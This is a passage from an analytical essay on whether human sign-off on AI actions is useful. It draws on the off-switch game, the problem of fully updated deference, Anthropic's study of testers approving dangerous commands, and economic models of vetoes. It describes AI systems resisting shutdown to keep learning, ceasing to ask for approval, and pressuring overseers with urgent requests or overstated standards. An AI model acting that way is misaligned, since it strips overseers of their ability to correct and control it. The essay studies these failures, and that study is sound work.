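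Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI never needs to ask if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't know, and that it can always ask if it knows nothing that she doesn't know. Whether to ask depends on whether she has something to add, and she may even if she is less informed overall. The minister knows far less ecology than the AI, but she may know more about the marsh and about which risks her country would accept.

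If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always leave the choice to her. If she can tell the AI everything she has observed, including her preferences, it never needs her approval. However, the human in this model can make perfect use of whatever the AI tells her, and a real minister could not do that with ten thousand pages of ecological data.

### An AI that has learned all it can

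An AI that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as MIRI's reply to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

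In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what the action is worth only from the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation, because an AI with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A capable AI has many other sources, such as people's past choices, their writing and their reactions to similar events.

Suppose that after such study the AI in the earlier example recognises 95% of good actions and wrongly accepts only 5% of bad ones. Deciding alone is then worth 8.55 − 0.25 = 8.3, compared with 5.7 for asking the fallible overseer without any study. If the AI studies first and then asks her about the actions that passed, the value is only about 6.8, because nearly everything she blocks at that stage is good. Her judgement is no worse than before, and the AI still cares only about what she wants, but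 it now has a reason to stop asking. An AI that expects to reach this point may also resist being switched off today so that it can learn.

One reply is that this would be good news. If the AI has learned what people want, they get 8.3 instead of 5.7, and nobody should mind that it no longer asks. On this view, the danger comes from AIs that learn the wrong thing, and an AI that starts by giving some probability to every wish humans might have would eventually settle on the right ones.

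The overseer wants the sign-off as protection against an AI that has learned the wrong thing. If the study in the example were worthless, so that the AI accepted 95% of good and bad actions alike, deciding alone would yield only 3.8, but the AI would still believe it was getting 8.3. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI could ask about colours for years without considering that people might not want the paperclips.

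Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the AI's model of what is valuable remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Neth argues that the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. But if people sometimes give the wrong answer, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify.

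Another reply is that no AI will ever learn everything, so it will always have some doubt and keep asking. It may keep asking for a long time, and a temporary safeguard is worth having. But a little doubt is not enough if the overseer also makes mistakes, since Rob stopped asking while it still thought there was a 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel.

Designers can at least avoid making an AI certain without reason. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a human first sends a robot a list of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from the list and then decides whether to act, do nothing or let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she sometimes chooses wrongly, deferring to her is never the best option for a robot that is certain of her tastes.

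They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept track of how uncertain their estimate of her tastes was sometimes deferred, while a robot that kept only its best estimate never did. This result is useful to designers, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a robot that handles uncertainty properly still becomes more certain as evidence accumulates. The robot in these simulations also starts with an accurate picture of what tastes are possible, an assumption that Carey and Neth doubt.

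### Why the argument needs shared goals

All of these results assume that the AI and the human share the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their game has no inherent misalignment, unlike economic models of companies and employees. Garber and colleagues call common payoffs a key feature behind the original result. The assumption suits an AI that is wrong about the facts or about the minister, but not one with different goals.

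Suppose that the AI in the earlier example doesn't care whether people benefit, and gains 10 whenever the action goes ahead because the action gives it control of laboratories. Acting without asking is then worth 10 to it. The fallible overseer approves 75% of its proposals (80% of the good ones, which make up 90%, and 30% of the rest), so asking her is worth 7.5. A perfect overseer would approve only the good 90%, so asking would be worth 9. No overseer can make asking worth more than 10, because a refusal only takes something away from the AI, and the AI has no use for information about what is good for the overseer.

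Uncertainty doesn't help either. An AI with different goals that is very unsure what the minister wants has a reason to study her, because understanding her wishes better would help it get her approval. Garber and colleagues' proof that more communication never makes things worse in their game also depends on shared payoffs, as does Benavoli and colleagues' result that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot.

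If such an AI does ask, it must have some other reason, such as a penalty, a lock it cannot open or a trained habit of asking regardless of its goals. Nayebi's separate score for deference is one example, and in *The Oversight Game* (2025) the AI learns from rewards when to ask, without relying on uncertainty about human preferences.

### What people catch in practice

The off-switch game shows that a well-meaning AI should ask an overseer who can tell good actions from bad. Experiments have to test whether real overseers can do this, and software agents now provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

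Most commands are harmless and even an excellent overseer would approve them, so the 97% approval rate isn't alarming by itself. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

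Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed the same throughout.

The automated check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. A second reviewer is most useful when it notices what the first one overlooks, but testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%.

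Suppose that the overseer in the earlier example approves 97% of good actions, like the users, and 86.4% of bad ones, like the testers. Asking her is then worth about 4.4, compared with 4 for letting the AI act. If she approves 95% of bad actions late in a session, asking is worth 3.98, slightly less than not asking. An automated check that blocked 89% of bad actions and 0.4% of good ones would be worth about 8.4. (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, gives the 0.4% rate for an earlier version of the check on Anthropic employees' ordinary work.) These rates come from different groups of people and different tasks, so the results give only a sense of scale.

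Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing permission requests with its own automated check as the default, and it advertises longer uninterrupted work as a benefit of the change. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, which makes the result more credible, but Anthropic chose the comparison. The result also makes the check look better than it is, because the check scored 89% on commands that were clearly dangerous. On 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the earlier version of the check missed 17%.

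The testers had less reason to be careful than most overseers because they were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where a wrong approval could not hurt them. A programmer who might lose a week of her own work would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. These sessions involved real work, but a model graded the harm, and the sessions were not randomly assigned, so the people who chose manual approval may have differed in other ways.

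On the other hand, the planted commands were easier to catch than many honest mistakes would be. Anyone who read them carefully could see the danger, whereas the text of a deletion command doesn't show whether a backup exists. The study measures whether people notice a visible danger in a routine stream of requests. Because no adversary chose the commands, it doesn't estimate how often people would stop an AI that was trying to get a harmful action past them, though that rate could hardly be higher than the one the study measured.

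Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. The 13.6% figure does not contradict this advice, because reviewing one decision known to be important is a different task from reviewing a request late in a long series. But the study did not test high-stakes review, so it gives no evidence that people do it well.

### Plans and commands

Users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of commands, which suggests that people may be better at saying what they want than at spotting technical danger. A plausible reason is that users know whether they want the result a plan describes, but may lack the knowledge and attention to judge what a command will do.

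Only the user could have identified some of the mistakes that Anthropic describes. One person asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate copies of a project's code, and Claude tried to delete copies on a shared server when the person may have meant only those on their own machine. Another asked it to cancel a job, and it chose the job with the most similar name. Claude was trying to help both times. A computer expert who did not know these users could have seen that the commands were destructive, but not what the users meant.

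The automated check also has trouble judging consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, asking an AI to clean up a proposed code change isn't clearly consent to overwrite the change's history. This suggests that software should look for dangerous operations and a person should say whether she wants the result.

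However, the rejection rates do not prove that people are good at correcting a mistaken AI. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, or as a convenient way to ask for a revision. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, in which case a higher rejection rate would not show better judgement. A fair test would give people a mix of plans that match and plans that contradict wishes they had already stated, and count how many of each they approved.

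People can misjudge their own wishes too. Neth notes that Alice might say she wants the hotel when she doesn't, because she is lying or deceiving herself. Approving the right plan also does not protect a user from a bad step within it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers who oversee coding agents often assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

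The minister's sign-off is therefore more likely to be useful if the AI asks her something she can answer. She cannot check whether another mosquito will fill the empty niche, but she can say whether she would accept a one-in-fifty risk of that in return for a steep fall in malaria, and whether the loss of some wetland species would change her mind. A well-meaning AI that had misjudged her wishes would learn something from her answers, but they would not correct its mistakes about ecology.

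### Attention and skill over time

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) predicts that overseers will get worse with practice, which it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the short-term part of this claim, that people stop paying attention after many approvals. But the testers had also just seen dozens of harmless requests, and it is reasonable to become less suspicious after that. The experiment cannot separate tiredness from growing trust, though the dangerous command gets through in both cases.

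In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help. Mitchell and colleagues have the same longer-term worry about AI agents. A programmer who lets an agent write all her code gradually becomes less familiar with it, and a beginner who does the same may never learn enough to recognise a mistake. In the formula for Δ, this loss of skill lowers the human's chance of deciding correctly, while the AI's improvement lowers the chance that there is anything to correct. Both changes give a well-meaning AI less reason to ask for approval.

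Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment. It draws on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' self-reports and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That evidence makes a decline in skill plausible, but it doesn't show how fast people who approve AI actions lose their skills or whether they recover them after a break.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent needs approval for one step in a longer plan. They suggest that overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, regularly do the work without AI, take turns and take breaks. These measures would take time, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

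They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes and Anthropic did with its testers. An overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or retrain.

The most serious risk they describe is that the approval process could change the AI itself. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward the AI for producing such proposals. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the original AI only wanted to help. Its mistakes would then become harder to see because it had learned how to get approval, and an AI that aims at approval instead of the overseer's interests no longer counts as well-meaning.

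## Approving a recommendation one cannot assess

The minister knows nothing about mosquitoes that the AI does not. She receives only a recommendation to release them, and because she cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, she can only follow it or ignore it. Following it may be sensible, since the AI could well be right. Economists have studied this position for decades in companies and legislatures, where decision-makers often approve proposals from people who know more and want something slightly different.

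### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. The top executives may in turn control the board, and they often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

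In their model, a principal hires an agent to find a project. There are at least three candidates, which look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one of them would be bad enough that nobody wants to pick blindly. The agent finds out what all the projects are worth with probability e, and the principal finds out with probability E. If she succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his wishes match hers. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, her expected payoff is

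EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose B is 10, α is 0.6, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and she succeeds 10% of the time. Her payoff is then 1 + 4.86 = 5.86. The agent effectively decides in 81% of cases, although she could overrule him in all of them.

Signing is a reasonable choice for her, not a lazy one, because refusing would give her nothing, a guess might pick the terrible project, and the agent's favourite is worth 6 to her on average. Aghion and Tirole note that overload and urgency shift more real authority to the agent, because both leave her less time to investigate. Outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they first get involved when the finished document arrives.

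The agent may prefer the minister to stay ignorant. Suppose his favourite project is worth 1 to him and hers is worth β. If she becomes informed with probability E and he does with probability e, his expected payoff is Eβ + (1 − E)e, which falls as E rises whenever e is larger than β. A very capable adviser nearly always finds the project it wants, so e is close to 1, and it loses from her investigations unless her choice would suit it almost as well. An AI with different goals would therefore have a reason to send her many requests with short deadlines, so that she has less time to investigate.

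The result that she should sign depends on α being positive, meaning that the agent's favourite is good for her on average. That is a fair assumption about an employee she chose and can dismiss, but the minister doesn't know whether it is true of the AI. If α were negative, she should refuse everything the AI recommended.

### An adviser that leans towards yes

In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) study a principal who must accept or reject a single project on the recommendation of a better-informed adviser. The project is either good or bad. If she rejects it, both get zero. If she accepts it, both lose the same amount on a bad project, but a good one gives the adviser an extra benefit b that the principal doesn't share. This b is the adviser's bias towards acceptance. Their examples include loan officers whose pay depends on completing loans and division managers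 who gain when headquarters funds their plans.

The adviser sees a signal s between 0 and 1, and a higher signal means that the project is more likely to be good. The principal sees only the recommendation. Suppose good and bad projects are equally likely to begin with, and a good one is worth 1 to her and a bad one −3. With the simplest signal, which Garfagnini and colleagues call linear, s then equals the probability that the project is good.

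With these payoffs she should accept only if that probability is at least 75%, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. Without advice she would refuse, since accepting would give her −1 on average. The adviser gains 1 + b from a good project, so it breaks even where s(1 + b) = 3(1 − s). It therefore recommends acceptance whenever s is above 3/(4 + b). A good project passes a cutoff t with probability 1 − t², and a bad one with probability (1 − t)². The results for four levels of bias are:

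| Bias b | Cutoff | Good projects recommended | Bad projects recommended | Chance that a recommended project is good | Her average payoff if she always follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 44% | 6% | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 64% | 16% | 80% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 82% | 33% | 71% | −0.08 |

With a bias of 1, for example, she gains 0.5 × 0.64 × 1 = 0.32 from good projects and loses 0.5 × 0.16 × 3 = 0.24 from bad ones. The gain is larger than the loss, so she accepts everything the adviser recommends. She would reject some of those projects if she could see the signal. A project with a 65% chance of being good is worth −0.40 to her, but she can't tell it apart from one with a 95% chance.

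Asking the adviser how confident it is doesn't help. If she approved only projects that it called 75% likely to be good, it would also say 75% about a project it thought was 65% likely to be good. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with many possible messages gives both sides the same payoffs as one in which the adviser can say only "accept" or "reject". So in this model, reasoning that she cannot check is no more useful to her than a simple recommendation to accept or reject.

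With a bias of 2 she breaks even. Above that she refuses every time, because a recommended project is no longer likely enough to be good. Proposition 1 in the paper gives this threshold. Proposition 2 shows that when the bias is small enough for her to follow the advice, the outcome is the same as if the adviser decided alone. When the bias is larger, she does better by keeping the decision. With a bias of 3, for example, she gets 0 by refusing and would get about −0.08 by delegating.

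An overseer with no information of her own does exactly as well as she would by always letting the adviser decide or always refusing, whichever is better for her. This agrees with the earlier proof about uninformed approval. Her right to refuse doesn't make the adviser more careful, because the adviser uses the same cutoff whether it decides or only recommends.

A well-meaning but mistaken AI has a bias of zero, and its mistakes come from the imperfect signal. The human approves everything it recommends, including the one project in eight that turns out to be bad, so her sign-off catches no errors. An AI with different goals has a large bias. Refusing its proposals protects her, but she refuses because of what she knows about the AI, and she learns nothing from the proposal that would change her answer.

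She can tolerate more bias when more of the projects are good. If 60% of them are good, she follows an adviser with a bias of up to 3, and if 70% are good, up to 8. Once 75% are good, she would accept without any advice, and she follows an adviser with any amount of bias, because an adviser that leans towards yes is believable when it says no.

Garfagnini and colleagues also ask what bias an adviser would choose if it could commit to one in advance. An adviser with a bias of 3 gets nothing, because the overseer refuses everything it recommends. If it could commit to the cutoff of an adviser with a bias of 2, she would be willing to accept its recommendations, and it would gain 1.125 on average while she still only broke even. An AI whose goals are too far from the overseer's therefore gains a lot by convincing her that its standards are stricter than they are.

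### A little information of her own

The picture changes if the overseer has some evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Garfagnini and colleagues give the principal a signal of the same kind as the adviser's, with independent errors. She then refuses when her own signal is very bad and accepts when it is very good, whatever the adviser recommends. In between she follows the advice. Solving their equations with the same payoffs as before gives these averages:

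| Bias b | Overseer with no information | Overseer with her own signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.148 |

The overseer would get 0.125 using only her own signal. An adviser with a bias of 3 is useless to an uninformed overseer but adds about 0.02 for one who can partly check its advice. In this version of the model, the adviser gives some useful advice however large its bias is, because the signals are occasionally close to conclusive.

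Her checking also makes the adviser less selective. With a bias of 2, it recommends projects with a signal above 0.5 when she does not check, and above about 0.18 when she does. Its recommendation matters only when her own evidence is fairly favourable but not decisive, so it can assume that she has already rejected the worst projects. So an overseer who starts to examine proposals should expect their quality to drop, even if the AI's goals have not changed.

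In the model she can also accept a project that the adviser recommends against. An ordinary sign-off doesn't allow this, because the AI never brings her the actions it dislikes, and nothing happens unless both are in favour. Garfagnini and colleagues treat that arrangement as a vote requiring unanimity, and prove that it is strictly worse for her than getting advice on every project. With a bias of 2 the difference is small, at 0.153 compared with 0.157.

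Assuming that the overseer knows as much as her adviser is generous. The paper notes that the same analysis works when one side has better information, and as her knowledge decreases, the benefit shrinks towards what it would be if she knew nothing. Her information must also be independent of the adviser's, so a minister who learned her ecology from the AI's briefing would add nothing.

### When the AI can choose how much to ask for

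Few proposals are a single project that the minister can only take or leave. An AI might propose a release on one island or across a continent, and she can see the difference even if she can't predict what either would do. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal who keeps a veto typically does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The veto can hurt her even if she never uses it, because the agent changes his proposals to avoid it.

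Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) analyse this kind of approval in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*. Suppose the best size for a release is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer wants a release of size θ, the AI wants θ + 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual size and the size they want. If she refuses the AI's recommendation, an existing programme of size 0.3 goes ahead. If she delegates the decision, the AI always chooses θ + 0.1, so she loses 0.01 every time.

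Now suppose she has a veto and θ is 0.32. The AI would like 0.42, but if she could infer θ from that proposal she would refuse it, because 0.3 is closer to what she wants. So the AI proposes 0.5 whenever θ is between 0.3 and 0.5. She then knows only that θ is in that range. On average 0.5 and 0.3 are equally good for her, so she has no reason to refuse. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.6 the AI proposes 0.7, and when θ is between 0.2 and 0.3 it settles for 0.3. For any other θ, it proposes the value it wants. Her average loss is about 0.0113, 13% more than under delegation.

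So a veto gives her releases that are too large and information that is too vague, while delegation gives her only the oversized releases. Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply this to doctors who earn more by treating more. A patient who can refuse treatment may be overtreated, and the doctor may also slant the diagnosis to prevent a refusal. In their model, the slanted diagnosis can do more harm than the overtreatment.

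They also prove that no other equilibrium in this setting is more informative, which strengthens Dessein's result. But they describe another equilibrium that is better for the overseer, in which she does exactly as well as under delegation. The harm from a veto therefore depends partly on which pattern of proposals and answers the two sides settle into.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if it makes the agent drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. The release example contains some cases like this. When θ is between 0.2 and 0.3, the AI settles for 0.3 although it prefers a higher value, and the overseer's average loss in those cases falls from 0.01 to about 0.0033.

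If all values of θ are equally likely, only a tenth of cases are in that range. If more than a quarter were, with the rest spread out as before, the veto would beat delegation. Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that this explains why Dessein and Marino disagree. Whether the veto is better depends on how often the overseer faces cases in which the fallback is nearly right and the AI would go further.

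Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, attributes the difference to the fallback, meaning what happens after a refusal. Neither Dessein nor Marino lets the principal choose it. Mylovanov shows that if she can, a veto can do at least as well as any other arrangement. With a bias of 0.1, she could cap the AI's requests by setting the fallback at 0.9. She would approve requests up to 0.9 and refuse larger ones, in which case 0.9 would go ahead. Her average loss would be about 0.0087, less than under delegation. A minister who can choose what follows a refusal has more influence than one whose only alternative is to do nothing, even if she knows no more about mosquitoes.

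None of this could happen in the accept-or-reject model, because an uninformed principal gives every recommendation the same answer, so the adviser has nothing to adjust. Once the overseer can see some difference between proposals, she can respond to it and the AI can anticipate her response, which can help or hurt her.

### An adviser that doesn't care what is true

The advisers discussed so far want roughly what the principal wants, plus a little more. Even the loan officer in the accept-or-reject model loses money on a bad loan. But an AI that wants a gene drive released because the project gives it control of laboratories might want the release whether or not the drive works. Garfagnini and colleagues note that an adviser whose preferences don't depend on the facts has infinite bias in their model. Such an adviser recommends everything, so its recommendation contains no information.

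Hu and Lei (2025) show in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that an overseer can still sometimes get information from such an adviser. In their example, a policy maker can keep the status quo, adopt a mild policy or adopt an aggressive one. The mild and aggressive policies are equally likely to be the right one, and only her adviser knows which is. The right policy is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −3 and the status quo 0. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo, whichever policy is right.

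If she always followed the advice, the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy. Instead, she announces that she will always approve the mild policy but will toss a coin to decide whether to approve the aggressive one. Both proposals are now worth 1 to the adviser, so it has no reason to lie. If it tells the truth, she gets 1 when the mild policy is right and an average of 0.5 when the aggressive one is, for an overall average of 0.75, compared with 0 if she refused everything.

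Hu and Lei prove that if she is more risk-averse than the adviser in choosing among the new policies, the best rule for her always takes this form, in which the only thing she does at random is veto. In a broader version, with policies on a scale, she always approves modest proposals and refuses ambitious ones more often the more ambitious they are, although the adviser proposes them only when the facts call for them.

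The rule has to match the adviser's goals exactly, because an adviser that doesn't care about the facts tells the truth only if it gains nothing by lying. If the adviser valued the aggressive policy at 3, a coin toss for it would be worth 1.5, so it would propose that policy every time and the overseer would average −0.5. If it valued the policy at 1.5, the coin toss would be worth only 0.75, so it would always propose the mild policy and she would average −1. An overseer might know a salesman's exact commission, but she is unlikely to know an AI's goals that precisely.

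She must also keep her word. When the adviser proposes the aggressive policy under this rule, she knows it is the right one, and she must still refuse it half the time. If she always approved it, the adviser would always propose it, and she would lose the information that made her want to approve it.

The trick also works only if there are at least two things to ask for. Suppose the only question is whether to release the mosquitoes. An AI that wants the release regardless will say whatever makes approval most likely, so she can remove its incentive to lie only by approving with the same probability whatever it says. That is uninformed approval, which never beats the better of delegating and refusing.

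### How much trust delegation takes

If approving a recommendation she can't assess amounts to delegating, the minister needs to know when delegation is reasonable. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) give a precise answer for an expert who shares her goals. They treat deferring as being willing to give the expert power of attorney, so that her decisions follow the expert's opinions. They then ask what she must think of those opinions to prefer this to deciding for herself, whatever the decision.

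Dorst and colleagues answer with a condition they call total trust. If she learned that the expert's estimate of the lives a release would save was at least 50,000, her own estimate would then have to be at least 50,000 too. The same must hold for every other quantity and threshold. They prove that she prefers to hand over every decision if and only if she totally trusts the expert.

Total trust allows the expert to be imperfect. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the expert gives 90% to the first if the first is true and 80% to the second if the second is true. Someone who starts at 50% for each should let the expert decide, although learning the expert's opinion would make her more confident than the expert is.

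Trusting an expert's decisions is still more demanding than trusting the expert's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three possible situations, to which a person assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She passes a strict test of trusting every probability the expert might state, including conditional ones. An option is worth 29, −3 and −13 in the three situations, so she expects −0.26 from it and would turn it down. But the expert would take it whichever situation is the true one. A minister who has good reason to rely on an AI's forecasts of particular events may therefore still lose by letting it decide what to do based on them.

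The theorem assumes that the expert wants what she wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues drop that assumption and let her be unsure of both the AI's beliefs and its goals. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision only if the two of them are nearly perfectly aligned. Whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer it too. If they differed on even one pair of actions, she would lose by delegating a choice between those two.

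Delegating some decisions requires much less. Dorst and colleagues note that people rely on a weather forecaster for tomorrow's rain without asking the forecaster which bananas to throw away. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts, and then decides for her. He values money differently from Alice, as he is more sensitive to small sums and less sensitive to large ones.

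Letting Bob decide earns Alice about 23 dollars on average. If Bob valued money exactly as she does, he would earn her about 29. His different goals therefore cost her about 6 dollars, but she still does much better than if she decided alone. Herrmann and colleagues also have her pay Bob 50 dollars, and delegation still scores better under their method. In dollars, though, she would be about 27 worse off, so the example supports their point only if the fee is below about 23.

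They add that a capable AI may have options that its principal lacks. If the AI's worst option were better for her than her own best option, she should delegate even to an AI that was trying to do her as much harm as possible. Conversely, an AI that shares most of her goals may be a bad choice if its abilities take it into situations that she would never have risked.

The minister can therefore sign sensibly without trusting the AI on everything. She needs to believe that its choices on decisions of this kind are better for her than refusing would be. For small, frequent decisions, she could learn this by delegating some and checking the results. Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and a minister cannot test the AI by releasing a series of species-wide gene drives.

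### When nobody knows the bias

Herrmann and colleagues criticise the older models for assuming that the principal knows how far the agent's goals differ from hers, which is unrealistic for AI. In the accept-or-reject model, the overseer's decisions depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose she thinks her adviser is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or a bias of 3. If she follows its recommendations, she gets 0.125 half the time and −0.08 half the time, which averages about 0.02. The chance that the AI is well-meaning therefore leads her to approve everything, including the proposals of an AI that she would have refused outright if she had known its goals.

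An AI whose goal is acceptance regardless of the facts is worse, because it recommends every project and following it gives her −1 on average. If she thinks her adviser is either this AI or one with no bias, she should follow the advice only if she is at least 89% sure it has no bias. At 89%, her expected gain (0.89 × 0.125) is about equal to her expected loss (0.11 × 1).

That threshold rises steeply with the stakes. Suppose a bad project loses 100 instead of 3, which is roughly the ratio in the mosquito example. An unbiased adviser then recommends only about one project in a hundred, because it must be nearly certain the project is good, and following its advice gains about 0.005 on average. The other AI still recommends everything, and following its advice loses 49.5 on average. The overseer would have to be 99.99% sure the AI was acting in good faith before she signed. A well-meaning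 adviser would rarely recommend something very dangerous, so such a recommendation is evidence about the AI as well as about the action. These figures assume that half of all projects are bad, and the threshold is much lower if most of them are good.

Uncertainty about the bias can also be a reason to keep the decision. Garfagnini and colleagues mention earlier work by Ottaviani, who found that a principal who is unsure of the agent's bias does better by listening and deciding for herself than by delegating. The finding doesn't carry over directly, because Ottaviani's principal can choose any action after hearing the advice, while the minister can only say yes or no.

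The models also assume that the principal knows how accurate the adviser is and what goals it might have, and that she updates her beliefs perfectly. The minister has no basis for saying that she is 89% or 99.99% sure of anything about the AI, and it may be able to talk her into a higher number. The known-bias models are therefore of little use for finding her threshold.

The earlier result about uninformed approval holds whether or not the overseer knows the AI's bias. The minister could therefore decide whether to sign before she opens the AI's message, unless she has other evidence, such as advice from a second adviser.

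## An AI that obeys the rule without sharing the overseer's goals

An overseer who cannot judge an AI's proposals needs some reason to rely on it. Proof that it shares her goals is a lot to ask for, and a weaker assurance might be enough. Suppose the minister knew only that her AI would wait for her answer and abide by it. Her refusals would then stop even an AI with different goals. Without those refusals, the sign-off in the mosquito example would do worse than a standing refusal.

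Compliance would also solve a problem with well-meaning AIs, which can stop asking for sign-off once they are confident, as Rob did in Neth's hotel example. An AI that obeys the rule for its own reasons, or for no reason at all, keeps asking even when it is confident.

### Four kinds of AI

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains an argument for training models to accept oversight even though nobody knows whether their values are good. Askell and colleagues call a model "broadly safe" if it does not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. In a sign-off that comes down to compliance, but their idea is wider. It also covers accepting shutdown and retraining, not deceiving the people in charge and not hiding from monitoring. They then consider four cases:

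| | Supports oversight | Undermines oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose very little | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can avert the disaster | Possible catastrophe |

They conclude that making a model support oversight has small expected downsides and large expected benefits. The document dates from January 2026, and they expect to change it in important ways.

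The argument depends on some quantities that the table leaves out. Let p be the probability that a model has bad values, D the damage it would do if nobody stopped it, and K what people lose when a good model defers to them. Let c be the chance that a model with bad values complies anyway, and s the chance that someone sees what it is doing and stops it. Training for compliance is then worthwhile if

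p × c × s × D > (1 − p) × K

If p is 1%, D is 1,000 and K is 1, the product of c and s only has to exceed about 0.1. It would if bad models complied half the time and people caught a quarter of what the compliant ones tried. The argument can therefore hold despite considerable doubt about each premise, but it fails if c or s is close to zero.

### What a good AI loses by deferring

Askell and colleagues think there could be some cases, though probably not many, in which it would be catastrophic for a model with good values to accept correction. Under their rules, Claude should not undermine human oversight even to prevent someone else from carrying out a bioweapons attack. They also say that they may be restricting a trustworthy model in ways they would regret if they could verify its values, and that they "feel the pain of this tension".

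Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks they need not feel bad about it. He argues that if people knew which humans they could trust, most of the ways society organises itself would look silly too. People accept checks on each other because they lack that knowledge, and the same reason applies to AI.

For sign-off, K is the gain lost when the overseer refuses good proposals, plus the loss from waiting for her decision. The minister loses only about 5% of the value of the good releases by refusing some of them. That loss grows as AI improves, so the premise is most likely to hold while AIs still make many mistakes. Askell and colleagues present the priority on oversight as a policy for the current period and intend to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

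Complying with a shutdown also requires less of an AI than obeying every instruction. Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's lead authors, distinguished the two in a talk at Yale Law School, where he spoke for himself and not for Anthropic. He said Claude may refuse to build a bioweapon, even for Anthropic, but should not resist if Anthropic shuts it down. He pointed out that in human life, the person who can fire you need not be the person whose instructions you follow. He added that the arrangement is "not costless", because AIs that did most of the work in an economy could shut down institutions just by refusing to work.

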